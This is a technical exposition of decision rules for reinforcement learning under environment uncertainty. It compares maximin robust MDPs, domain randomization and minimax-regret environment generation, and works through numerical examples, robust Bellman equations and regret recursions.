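# Regret-based environment generation compared with robust adversarial reinforcement learning and robust MDPs

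## Choosing a policy when the environment is uncertain

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it numerical rewards. Engineers usually run the trials in a simulator, since a real robot is slow and can break when it falls. But the simulator never exactly matches the place where the agent will work. The real floor may be more slippery, the load heavier, or the corridors laid out differently, so an agent trained in a single simulated environment may fail in the real one. A common remedy is to train it on many environments, and the designer has to decide which ones. Robust Markov decision processes and robust adversarial reinforcement learning prepare the agent for the worst environment in some set. Regret-based environment generation trains it in environments where its reward falls furthest short of the best achievable. These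 aims can favour different behaviour, as small tables of numbers can show.

### Policies and values

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, builds it from a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every current state and action. "Markov" means that the current state and action are all one needs to predict the next state. A policy is a rule that turns what the agent has observed so far into an action, or into probabilities over actions. The return is the sum of rewards that the policy collects in an episode, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The policy's value is its expected return:

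$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

One of Grand-Clément's examples has three states. From the start state, the first action leads to a good state with probability $p$ and otherwise to a bad one, and the second action swaps the two probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start state. With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the first action has a value of about $4.74p$, and always taking the second about $4.74(1-p)$. Someone who does not know $p$ cannot tell which is better. Choosing between the actions with a fair coin at each visit to the start state has a value of about 2.37 whatever $p$ is.

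The agent often cannot see the full state. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models this by giving the agent an observation instead. In the mazes used in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020), the agent sees a 5 by 5 patch of a 15 by 15 grid. A policy with memory can discover features of the environment as it acts, such as where the walls are or how slippery the floor is.

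### Environments with open parameters

Dennis and colleagues write $\theta$ for whatever the designer leaves unspecified in an environment. Fixing $\theta$ gives a fully specified environment, or level. The parameter can be a single friction value, a sequence of forces on a robot with one force per time step, or the positions of all the walls in a maze. In the three-state example, it is $p$. The same notation therefore covers methods that look unrelated. The value of policy $\pi$ in the environment with parameter $\theta$ is $V(\pi,\theta)$, and the uncertainty set $\Theta$ contains all the settings in which the policy should perform well. Dennis and colleagues use the term unsupervised environment design for choosing $\theta$ automatically during training, given only an environment with unspecified parameters. They then test the trained policy for zero-shot transfer, which is its performance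 in environments outside the training set without further training.

A designer can handle an unknown $\theta$ by imagining that an adversary picks it. This sets up a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The protagonist, which is the agent the designer wants to use, seeks a high value, and the adversary seeks a low one. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The strategies may be mixed, meaning that a player may choose at random among several options with fixed probabilities.

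### Three decision rules

When the designer has no idea how likely each $\theta$ is, decision theorists call the choice of policy a decision under ignorance. They had developed the main rules for such decisions by the early 1950s.

The oldest rule treats every setting as equally likely and maximises the average value:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(\Theta)}\left[V(\pi,\theta)\right]$$

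*Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson, 2022) traces the assumption of equal probabilities to Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1774. Domain randomization applies the same assumption to training by drawing $\theta$ for each episode from a fixed distribution, usually a uniform one.

The maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald set out in 1950, needs no probabilities for $\theta$. It ranks each policy by its worst case:

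$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\theta \in \Theta}\ V(\pi,\theta)$$

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, revised from the 1954 edition), Savage thinks Wald probably owed much to John von Neumann's work on zero-sum games, whose mathematics is almost identical to Wald's.

Savage's own variant, from 1951, replaces the value with the regret, the gap between the best value any available policy could reach in an environment and the value that $\pi$ reaches there:

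$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\theta) - V(\pi,\theta)$$

Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta \in \Theta}\ \mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\theta)$$

The names of these rules are easy to confuse. Maximising the smallest value is the same as minimising the largest negated value, so papers on reinforcement learning often call maximin training "minimax". Dennis and colleagues do this too, and list their "minimax adversary" under the maximin rule. Savage uses "the minimax rule" to mean minimax regret, and calls regret "loss" because he found the word "regret" emotionally charged.

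Savage thought maximin untenable for statistics, and explained why with the example of a ladder that may be defective. Replacing the ladder yields −1 unit of utility whether or not it is defective. Using it yields 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective. Under maximin, the owner replaces the ladder even if a test, however reliable, indicates that it is sound. This is because the best possible payoff with a defective ladder is −1, and only always replacing the ladder guarantees that payoff.

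Following the test can be the better choice under minimax regret even when it is the worse choice under maximin. Suppose the test is right nine times in ten. An owner who follows it averages −1.9 with a defective ladder and 0.8 with a sound one. The best achievable values are −1 and 1, so the regrets are 0.9 and 0.2. Always replacing the ladder has a regret of 2 when the ladder is sound, so following the test is better under minimax regret. Under maximin, always replacing is better because its worst value is −1, compared with −1.9 for following the test. This difference matters in reinforcement learning, where a policy is useful largely because it responds to what the agent observes.

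### Two payoff tables

Dennis and colleagues make a similar point with two small tables. The tables accompany a theorem that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that success and failure are far enough apart in value. They count a value of 75 or more as success and 0 or less as failure. The first table has two policies and two environments, and its last three columns show the quantities each rule compares.

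| Policy | $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ | Average | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | −1 | 49.5 | −1 | 1 |

Maximin picks A because A's worst case is 0 and B's is −1. Minimax regret picks B, and so does maximizing the average. Neither policy can succeed in $\theta_2$, yet maximin chooses based on that environment alone, giving up 100 in $\theta_1$ to save 1 in $\theta_2$. Someone who could not tolerate losing that 1 would still want A, but a robot's designer usually would not.

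In the second table, choosing the policy with the highest average leads to the wrong choice. The table has five environments and six policies. Policy A earns 75 in every environment. Policies B to F each earn 100 in four environments and 0 in the other, which differs for each policy.

| Policy | Value in the five environments | Average | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 in all five | 75 | 75 | 25 |
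| B, C, D, E or F | 100 in four, 0 in one | 80 | 0 | 100 |

Policies B to F all have a higher average than A, even though each of them fails outright in some environment and A never fails. For any fixed probabilities over the five environments, the mean of the expected values of B to F is 80, so at least one of them reaches 80 or more and beats A. A designer who uses domain randomization therefore cannot arrive at A by adjusting the distribution.

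Maximin and minimax regret both pick A here because the best achievable value is 100 in every environment. Regret is therefore 100 minus the value, so the policy with the highest worst-case value also has the lowest maximum regret. The two rules can differ only when the best achievable value varies across environments. According to Savage, Wald regarded problems as typical when the best achievable result is zero in every state, and in such problems the two rules are equivalent. The best achievable value does vary in a set of randomly built mazes where some have no path to the goal.

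The case for A depends on choosing a single policy. Suppose the agent may draw one of B to F at random before each episode, with equal probabilities. This mixture has value 80 and regret 20 in every environment, against 75 and 25 for A, so both maximin and minimax regret prefer it. The mixture and an adversary that draws $\theta$ uniformly also form a Nash equilibrium, because no policy averages more than 80 against that adversary and the mixture's value is 80 whichever $\theta$ the adversary chooses. But the mixture fails in one episode out of five, so whether it improves on A depends on whether the designer wants a high expected value in every environment or success in every episode. Mixing hardly matters in the first table, where the mixture that minimizes the maximum regret uses B with probability 100/101.

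### What each rule gets wrong

John Milnor's RAND memorandum *Games Against Nature* (1951) compared such rules systematically against a list of properties that a sensible rule should have. He reused the title for an article in *Decision Processes*, a 1954 volume on decision-making. In a review of that volume, Suppes (1955) reported that none of four rules (Laplace's, Wald's, Savage's, and Leonid Hurwicz's extension of Wald's) has all the properties, but that each is the only rule that has a particular subset of them.

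Laplace's rule depends on how one divides up the possibilities. In Gustafsson's example, one option pays 8 and 2 in two states and another pays 1 and 7, so the averages are 5 and 4. If one splits the second state into two states with the same payoffs, the averages become 4 and 5. The same thing happens in a simulator. If friction ranges from 0.01 to 1, drawing it uniformly gives a value below 0.1 about 9% of the time, while drawing its logarithm uniformly does so half the time. These two uniform distributions can train different policies.

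Maximin has a different weakness, which the TU Delft lecture slides *Games Against Nature* (2010) describe. Adding the same bonus to every payoff in one state can change which policy it chooses. Adding 10 to both policies' payoffs in $\theta_2$ of the first table makes the worst values 0 for A and 9 for B, so maximin switches to B. The bonus doesn't change which policy does better in either environment, and the regrets stay the same.

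Maximin and minimax regret also both rank policies only by their worst case. Under maximin, a policy that earns 0 in one environment and 100 in another ties with one that earns 0 in both. Minimax regret can produce similar ties. Savage's remedy was a second principle, admissibility, which discards any option if another does at least as well in every case and better in at least one.

Minimax regret has a specific flaw, which is that its ranking of two policies can depend on whether a third is available. For example, a walking robot might have a fast gait and a cautious one for a floor that may be dry or icy. Adding a skating gait that works only on ice can change which of the first two ranks higher.

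| Gait | Dry floor | Icy floor | Largest regret without skating | Largest regret with skating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 80 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Cautious | 30 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Skating | 0 | 120 | – | 80 |

With two gaits, the best achievable values are 80 on the dry floor and 60 on the ice, and minimax regret picks the fast gait. Adding a skating gait raises the best value on ice to 120. The fast gait now falls 100 short there, so minimax regret picks the cautious gait, even though the robot does not use the skating gait. The averages and worst values of the two original gaits have not changed, so neither of the other rules would reverse their order.

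Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, show that such reversals cannot occur if, in every state, some existing option does at least as well as the new one. The new option then leaves the best achievable value in each state unchanged. Skating violates this condition because it does better on ice than any existing gait. The table compares single gaits, but Savage shows that adding an option can also change which of the old options is chosen when mixing is allowed.

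The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this as an objection. Following the rule can be like switching from chicken to duck on hearing that the butcher also has goose. Savage conceded that it would be absurd to call the chosen option the best available, but he said that he knew of nobody who made that claim, and that the rule was only a rule of thumb for cases where the idea of a best option is unavailable. In his 1971 preface to the new edition, he went further and counted minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of statistics.

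When a policy is learned, the available policies are those its neural network can represent. A larger network, or one with memory, can raise the best achievable value in some levels but not others. A fixed policy's regret then rises in the levels where that value rose. The best achievable value in a complicated level is usually unknown, so a training method has to estimate it, and a poor estimate can make it train on the wrong levels.

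Methods for training under uncertainty differ in which of these rules they follow and in what they let the adversary control. In a robust MDP, the adversary picks transition probabilities from an uncertainty set. This set is often rectangular, meaning that the adversary can choose the worst case separately for each state. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, the adversary applies forces to a simulated robot's body. Active domain randomization uses a learned sampler, which is not strictly an adversary, to choose simulator settings such as friction, favouring those where the policy fares differently than in a reference environment. PAIRED, the regret-based method of Dennis and colleagues, lets the adversary place the walls, the goal and the agent's starting point in a maze, or set the torques on a robot's joints, and rewards it for the protagonist's estimated regret. Two other lines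 of work connect these families. One computes minimax regret in MDPs with uncertain dynamics, so the adversary again controls how the environment responds to actions. The other compares worst-case, average and regret training when the adversary can choose parameter settings that may make the task impossible.

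## Planning for the worst case in robust Markov decision processes

A robust MDP applies the maximin rule to a task where the designer knows the rewards but not exactly how actions change the state. Engineers usually estimate transition probabilities from limited data, and a policy that is optimal for the estimates can do badly if they are wrong. The open parameter $\theta$ is therefore the whole table $P$ of transition probabilities, and the uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ (many papers call it the ambiguity set) contains every table that the designer considers plausible. The problem is to find

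$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ V(\pi,P)$$

*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) lists applications of robust MDPs in medical decision-making, production planning and energy systems. Satia and Lave studied robust MDPs in 1973, but the modern theory dates from 2005, when Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, solved a large class of them by dynamic programming, which calculates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem extended the method to a wider class in 2013 and showed that the problem is computationally hard when the uncertainty set has no special structure. Grand-Clément's notes of November 2026 bring these results together, and most of the theory below follows them.

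### A safe action and a risky one

Suppose a machine has two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1 and leaves the machine running. The risky action gives a reward of 2, but with probability $p$ it stops the machine permanently, so there is no further reward. The designer knows only that $p$ lies between 0 and 0.2. The discount factor is 0.9.

Always playing safe is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. The value $v$ of always taking the risk satisfies $v = 2 + 0.9(1-p)v$, so

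$$v = \frac{2}{0.1 + 0.9p}$$

Always taking the risk is worth 20 if $p=0$ and 7.14 if $p=0.2$. Choosing between the actions at random doesn't help, because the worst-case value falls steadily from 10 to 7.14 as the probability of taking the risk rises. The maximin policy is therefore to play safe forever. A designer who treated all values of $p$ as equally likely would prefer always taking the risk, which is worth 11.4 on average. If $p$ is 0, playing safe has a regret of 10.

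Comparing policies directly solves this example because it has a single decision. A task with 100 states and five actions has about $10^{70}$ deterministic policies, each with its own worst case, so larger problems need a different method.

### The robust Bellman equation

Dynamic programming works in an ordinary MDP because the agent can choose its action in one state without restricting its choices in others. Rectangularity gives the adversary the same freedom. An uncertainty set is $(s,a)$-rectangular if the adversary can choose the transition probabilities for each pair of state $s$ and action $a$ separately, from a set $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ that does not depend on its other choices. The optimal worst-case values then satisfy the robust Bellman equation:

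$$v(s) = \max_{a}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\ \sum_{s'} p(s')\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\right]$$

The sum is the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the resulting state. An ordinary Bellman equation has the same form without the minimum.

A set is $s$-rectangular if the adversary's choices are independent across states but may be linked across the actions within a state. Every $(s,a)$-rectangular set is also $s$-rectangular. In the wider class, the agent chooses a distribution $\pi(\cdot\mid s)$ over actions, and the adversary replies with transition probabilities for all actions in that state at once:

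$$v(s) = \max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\ \min_{P_s\in\mathcal{P}_s}\ \sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'} P_s(s'\mid a)\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\right]$$

Robust value iteration solves either equation by repetition. It starts with any guess for the values, puts the guess into the right-hand side, takes the result as the next guess and continues. In the machine example, the adversary's best choice is $p=0.2$ whenever the machine's future value is positive, so each step computes

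$$v_{t+1} = \max\{\,1 + 0.9v_t,\ \ 2 + 0.72v_t\,\}$$

The factor 0.72 is the discount of 0.9 times the 0.8 probability of surviving. Starting from 0, the first six steps are as follows.

| Step | Safe | Risky, with $p=0.2$ | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.80 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| 3 | 4.10 | 4.48 | 4.48 |
| 4 | 5.03 | 5.22 | 5.22 |
| 5 | 5.70 | 5.76 | 5.76 |
| 6 | 6.18 | 6.15 | 6.18 |

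The value after $t$ steps is what the agent can guarantee if only $t$ rewards remain. With five or fewer left, the extra reward from the risky action outweighs the risk of losing the rest. From the sixth step on, the machine's future rewards are worth more than $1/0.18 \approx 5.56$, so the safe action is better. The gap between the value and 10 then shrinks by a tenth at each step and falls below 0.01 at step 63.

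This convergence does not depend on the details of the example. Suppose two guesses, $v$ and $w$, differ by at most $d$ in every state. For any fixed action and transition probabilities, the right-hand sides then differ by at most $\gamma d$, since the probabilities sum to 1 and the discount multiplies the next state's value. Taking a minimum and then a maximum of quantities that each change by at most $\gamma d$ cannot produce a larger change. So if $T$ stands for one application of the right-hand side,

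$$\|Tv - Tw\|_\infty \le \gamma\,\|v-w\|_\infty$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest difference in any state. An operator with this property is a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point $v^*$, and after $t$ steps the error is at most $\gamma^t$ times the initial error. In practice one can stop when a further step changes no value by more than $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$, which guarantees that every value is within $\epsilon$ of $v^*$.

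Grand-Clément points out that the contraction argument does not need rectangularity, so the iteration converges for any closed uncertainty set. Without rectangularity, though, it may not converge to the values of the original problem. The operator takes the worst case separately for each state, so it can combine the worst probabilities for one state with the worst for another even if no single table in the set contains both.

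### When the agent should randomise

If the uncertainty set is closed and $(s,a)$-rectangular, some optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state. With an $s$-rectangular set, the agent may need to randomize between actions. In the three-state example from the previous section, for instance, the first action leads to the good state with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$. If $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1, the adversary can hold an agent that always plays the same action to a value of 0. An agent that chooses by flipping a fair coin is still guaranteed 2.37, because its probability of moving to the good state is $1/2$ for every $p$.

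The guarantee depends on this link between the actions. Under an $(s,a)$-rectangular version of the same set, the adversary could send both actions to the bad state, and every policy would have a worst-case value of 0.

Grand-Clément proves that the number of actions the agent needs to mix in each state is at most one more than the dimension of that state's uncertainty set, so a single unknown number like $p$ never requires more than two. The optimal probabilities can be irrational, in which case an algorithm that works with fractions can only approximate them. In another of his examples, with two states, two actions and whole-number rewards, the only optimal stationary policy plays the first action with probability $\sqrt{3}-1$, or about 0.73.

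### Fixed and stepwise adversaries

By definition, the adversary in a robust MDP picks one table of probabilities for the whole run. Under rectangularity, a stepwise adversary, which can pick a new table from the set at every time step, is often not much more dangerous.

If the agent's policy is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the current state, the adversary faces its own MDP. The adversary's action in each state is a choice of transition probabilities, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that makes the same choice on every visit to a state. For a closed $s$-rectangular set, the adversary's MDP does too, so the adversary gains nothing from being able to change its choice between visits.

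For the two optimal values to agree, the agent must also have a stationary optimal policy against the fixed adversary. It has one if the set is closed and either $(s,a)$-rectangular or both $s$-rectangular and convex, meaning that the set contains every mixture of its members. In *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) derive a more general equivalence between fixed and time-varying adversaries from the fact that dynamic programming can compute the worst case of a stationary policy.

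Convexity matters in the coin example. Suppose $p$ is fixed at either 0 or 1. The agent can flip a coin once, see which state it reaches, and from then on choose the action that leads to the good state. This guarantees 4.29, compared with 2.37 for the best stationary policy. A stepwise adversary can change $p$ before the next visit, so the first observation is worthless and the agent can guarantee only 2.37. If the set instead contains every $p$ from 0 to 1, a fixed adversary can choose one half, which leaves the agent nothing useful to learn.

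So a designer who adopts a convex rectangular set for tractability gets policies that do not rely on learning about the environment during the run. This is a drawback when the unknown quantity, such as a floor's friction, stays roughly constant.

### Why general sets are hard

Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for one given policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Grand-Clément gives a short proof using the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the problem of deciding whether a route through a network can visit every point exactly once and return to its start.

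Each of the network's $n$ points becomes a state with a single action. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the starting point and 0 elsewhere. The adversary may choose any transition probabilities that follow the network's connections, provided that the probabilities leading into each point also sum to 1. This condition caps the average time between visits to the start at $n$ steps. The adversary does best by delaying each return as long as it can. The lowest conceivable value, $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, requires a return after exactly $n$ steps every time, which is possible only if the network has a Hamiltonian cycle. An algorithm that could check whether the worst case is this low would therefore also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

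The condition on incoming probabilities violates rectangularity because it links the adversary's choices in different states. Other links can be harmless, but Grand-Clément and colleagues show that essentially no sets more general than rectangular ones have a Bellman equation that holds for all possible rewards. Some non-rectangular sets do have one when rewards depend only on the current state and action, and not on the next state.

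### Building the set and reading the guarantee

The designer still has to choose the set. The simplest option is to give each transition probability a lower and an upper limit, as in the machine example. A more common choice is a ball containing every distribution within some distance of an estimate. If the designer estimates $p$ at 0.1 and allows the absolute errors in the probabilities of ending and surviving to sum to at most 0.2, the ball is the interval from 0 to 0.2.

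The choice of distance can change the maximin policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a popular measure of how far one distribution is from another, is infinite if a distribution allows an outcome that the estimate gives probability zero. Suppose nobody has yet seen the risky action end the task, so the designer estimates $p$ at 0. A Kullback–Leibler ball around that estimate contains only $p=0$, however large its radius, and the maximin policy always takes the risky action. A ball based on absolute errors also includes some positive values of $p$.

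A third approach sets the size from data, using a confidence region that contains the true probabilities with a chosen frequency. If an engineer has tried the risky action 14 times without an ending, a value of $p$ above 0.2 would have produced such a run less than 5% of the time. A 95% confidence region therefore excludes those values, leaving roughly the interval in the example.

The region gives a guarantee about the real system. Let $P_0$ be the true table, $\hat\pi$ the maximin policy for the set built from the data, and $z$ its computed worst-case value. Then

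$$\Pr\left[V(\hat\pi,P_0)\ge z\right]\ \ge\ \Pr\left[P_0\in\mathcal{P}\right]$$

Whenever the set contains the true table, the policy's true value is at least its minimum value over the set. If the set is a 95% confidence region, the computed minimum is therefore a lower bound on the true value at least 95% of the time.

The guarantee doesn't show how far above the floor the policy will perform, or whether another policy would do much better in the true system. It also holds only if the whole table is in the set. If 100 state–action pairs each have an independent 95% region, all the regions contain the true probabilities only 0.6% of the time. To reach 95% overall, each region needs a confidence of about 99.95%, which makes it larger and the policy more cautious. The formula also assumes that a single constant table describes the real system. For a stationary policy and a rectangular set,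 the floor still holds if the probabilities change over time but stay inside the set, because an adversary that can change them at each step can do no more damage than one that must keep them fixed. The floor no longer holds if the state is defined incorrectly.

### Are rectangular sets too cautious?

The usual complaint about robust MDPs is that they protect against combinations of worst cases that could not occur together. Goyal and Grand-Clément, in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), call rectangular sets quite conservative because they cannot represent relations between the transition probabilities of different states.

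A small example in Grand-Clément's notes shows how rectangularity can lower the value an agent can guarantee. One unknown number $p$ between 0 and 1 governs two states, the agent is equally likely to start in either, and only its first reward counts. In the first state, its better action gives an average reward of $1-p$. In the second, it can take a sure 0 or a gamble with an average reward of $2p-1$. If the adversary may set $p$ separately in each state, as in the rectangular model, it chooses 1 in the first and 0 in the second. The gamble is then never worth taking, and the best guaranteed value is 0. But if the same $p$ applies in both states, the agent can hedge by gambling half the time in the second state. Raising $p$ then lowers its average reward in the first state by as much as it raises it in the second, so its overall average is 0.25 whatever $p$ is.

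Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular $L_p$ Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the problem gets worse as states are added. They compare a ball, which limits the total error over all states, with the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The ball's share of the rectangular set's volume shrinks exponentially with the number of states. Most of that volume lies near the corners, where the estimates are badly wrong in many states at once, which Kumar and colleagues consider highly unlikely. With one unknown number per state and 100 states, a corner is ten times as far from the estimate as the surface of the ball.

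This argument is strongest when the errors in different states are independent. A floor that is more slippery than expected changes the probabilities in every state together, so large errors everywhere are quite plausible, but only in particular combinations. Volume is also an indirect measure, because the maximin value depends only on the worst table, not on how many bad tables there are.

One reply is to keep rectangularity but use $s$-rectangular sets. Ho and colleagues study sets that give the adversary a budget in each state to divide among the actions. The adversary can then no longer make every action as bad as possible at once, and the resulting policies typically perform better. Their algorithms run several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers on these problems, and are often only a logarithmic factor slower than ordinary MDP methods. But each budget covers only one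 state, so this approach would not recover the 0.25 in the example above.

Kumar and colleagues instead keep the ball. They show that it is a union of infinitely many $(s,a)$-rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the total error among states and actions. The adversary then has to find the most damaging division. They use this to compute the worst case of a given policy, and in their experiments the method clearly outperforms brute-force search. However, computing a policy's worst case is only part of finding the best policy, and the method assumes that the ball is small enough that every table in it consists of valid probabilities.

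Other non-rectangular sets turn out to be less useful than they seemed. In the best-known kind, called $r$-rectangular, all transition probabilities are mixtures of a few underlying factors, which the adversary chooses independently. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that when rewards do not depend on the next state, a policy's worst case over such a set equals its worst case over the smallest rectangular set that contains it, so the extra realism does not change the result. It seems that a designer who wants linking states to make the result less cautious will usually have to give up the Bellman equation, as Kumar and colleagues do.

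More data helps in a different way, by making the set smaller. In the machine example, always taking the risk is worth at least 10 when $p$ is at most $1/9$. After 14 trials without an ending, the maximin policy still plays safe. After 26, a 95% region excludes every $p$ above $1/9$, and the policy switches to taking the risk. Much of what looks like excessive caution may therefore reflect how little the designer knows. But data on each state separately cannot fix a set of the wrong shape, and in the two-state example the adversary would keep its unrealistic freedom until the interval for $p$ was very narrow.

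### From tables to neural networks

Value iteration as described so far needs a list of states and a known uncertainty set. A robot's joint angles and speeds are continuous, so a neural network has to estimate the values, usually from samples of experience. This makes the robust Bellman equation harder to use.

Suppose a simulator runs the machine with $p=0.1$, and the designer wants protection up to $p=0.2$. Ordinary Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action from observed transitions, averages the values of the observed next states. That average tends to $0.9v$, while the robust equation uses $0.8v$, and more samples from the same simulator will not remove this bias. *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects it by resampling the observed next states so that bad ones appear more often. In the example, counting one in nine survivals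 as an ending would give $0.8v$, since $0.9 \times 8/9 = 0.8$. The method applies to sets based on total variation, which is half the sum of absolute errors, and does not need explicit estimates of the transition probabilities.

Proofs for methods that approximate the values are still partial. *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2025) compares methods, including one that provably converges when it stores a separate value for each state and action. The neural version of that method has only experimental support.

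*Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) handles large problems more directly. The method trains several neural networks to predict the next state and reward from a fixed dataset, and treats their predictions as the uncertainty set. For each state and action, the update uses whichever network gives the lowest value. The networks agree where data are plentiful, so the update there is close to an ordinary one. They tend to disagree about actions with little data, which makes the method pessimistic about those actions. This protection can fail if the networks share the same error, because the true dynamics then lie outside the uncertainty set.

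Results from a large benchmark suggest that robust training helps modestly. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 14 robust methods with 6 standard ones on 220 altered versions of locomotion, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. They trained each method with five random seeds and tested it for 20 episodes per condition. Scores were normalized so that 0 and 100 were fixed reference returns for each task. The robust methods led by 10.3 points under the mildest changes and by 5.1 under the most severe. Scores in both groups fell as the changes grew.

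These averages are only indirect evidence about robust MDPs, because only a few of the 14 methods use a worst case over transition probabilities. Others randomise the simulator, disturb the agent's observations or use robust adversarial reinforcement learning. RFQI, one of the few that use a worst case over transition probabilities, replaces the usual learning target with a robust Bellman update. It learns from fixed datasets, and most of the methods that do so scored close to the standard algorithms they were built on. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may be because the datasets cover few of the conditions in the tests, or because methods that learn from fixed datasets often already use cautious updates to avoid overestimating values, which may leave less for robustness to add.

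## Computing minimax regret exactly in uncertain Markov decision processes

Planning researchers were ranking policies by their largest regret more than a decade before PAIRED used regret to generate environments. Using minimax regret instead of maximin can reverse the decision in a robust MDP. In the machine example, the risky action pays 2 instead of 1 but may stop the machine permanently, with a probability $p$ of at most 0.2. Maximin always selects the safe action, which has a regret of 10 if $p$ is 0. Always taking the risky action has no regret until $p$ passes $1/9$, and at $p=0.2$ its regret is only $10-7.14=2.86$. Minimax regret therefore selects the risky action.

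Mixing the two actions reduces the largest regret further. If the agent takes the risk with probability $q$ at every step, its value is $(1+q)/(0.1+0.9pq)$. Its regret is $10(1-q)$ at $p=0$ and $10-(1+q)/(0.1+0.18q)$ at $p=0.2$. The larger of these two regrets is smallest when they are equal, which requires $1.8q^2=1$. So the best memoryless policy takes the risk with probability $q\approx0.745$, and its largest regret is about 2.55.

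An agent with memory can lower this to 2.22. It chooses at random, once at the start, either to take the risk forever (with probability $7/9$) or to play safe forever (with probability $2/9$). No policy can do better. If $p$ is 0 with probability $2/9$ and 0.2 otherwise, the best achievable value averages 12.22, while a policy that doesn't know $p$ can average at most 10, so its regret averages at least 2.22.

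The uncertainty set here is rectangular, so a maximin policy needs neither randomization nor memory. But both can reduce worst-case regret, even when the problem has only one decision and one unknown parameter.

### From uncertain rewards to uncertain dynamics

The first methods for minimax-regret planning in MDPs assumed known transition probabilities and uncertain rewards. Regan and Boutilier (2009) took this approach in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, as did Xu and Mannor (2009). Known transitions simplify the problem because they fix how often a policy visits each state, so the policy's value is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. Even so, Xu and Mannor showed that computing a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard in general.

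In *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues (2013) extended the approach to uncertain transitions by sampling a finite set of complete MDPs. Each sample specifies every reward and transition probability, so the set can represent dependence between uncertain values at different states, which a rectangular set cannot. They find the best deterministic memoryless policy with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solving the program becomes slow as the problem grows.

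They also proposed an approximation that takes less computation, cumulative expected myopic regret, which compares each action's immediate reward with the best immediate reward available in that state. It can be very inaccurate when an action has delayed consequences. In the machine example, the risky action always has the higher immediate reward, so always taking it has a myopic regret of 0 for every $p$. If $p$ could be 1, the myopic regret would still be 0, even though the policy would be worth 2 and its true regret would be 8. In a 2017 follow-up, Ahmed and others searched for policies with locally optimal regret, but only for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

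### A Bellman equation for regret

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, avoid the myopic approximation by comparing each action with optimal play over the whole remaining task. They work with costs and a goal state, but the idea is the same with discounted rewards. For an MDP with parameter $\theta$, let $V^*_\theta(s)$ be the best achievable value from state $s$. The loss from taking action $a$ once and playing optimally afterwards is

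$$g_\theta(s,a) = V^*_\theta(s) - \left[r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P_\theta(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*_\theta(s')\right]$$

A policy's regret is the loss at the current step plus the discounted regret from the next state onwards:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_\theta(s,\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\left[g_\theta(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P_\theta(s'\mid s,a)\,\mathrm{Regret}_\theta(s',\pi)\right]$$

The recursion works because the intermediate optimal values cancel. Each step's loss subtracts the optimal value of the next state, and the following step's loss adds it back. The losses therefore sum to the optimal value at the start minus the rewards that the policy collects.

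In the machine example with $p=0.2$, the optimal value is 10. Taking the risk once and then playing safe is worth $2+0.72\times10=9.2$, so the loss is 0.8. The regret $R$ of always taking the risk satisfies $R=0.8+0.72R$, which gives 2.86 again. With $p=0$, playing safe loses 1 at every step, so the regret of always playing safe satisfies $R=1+0.9R$, which gives 10.

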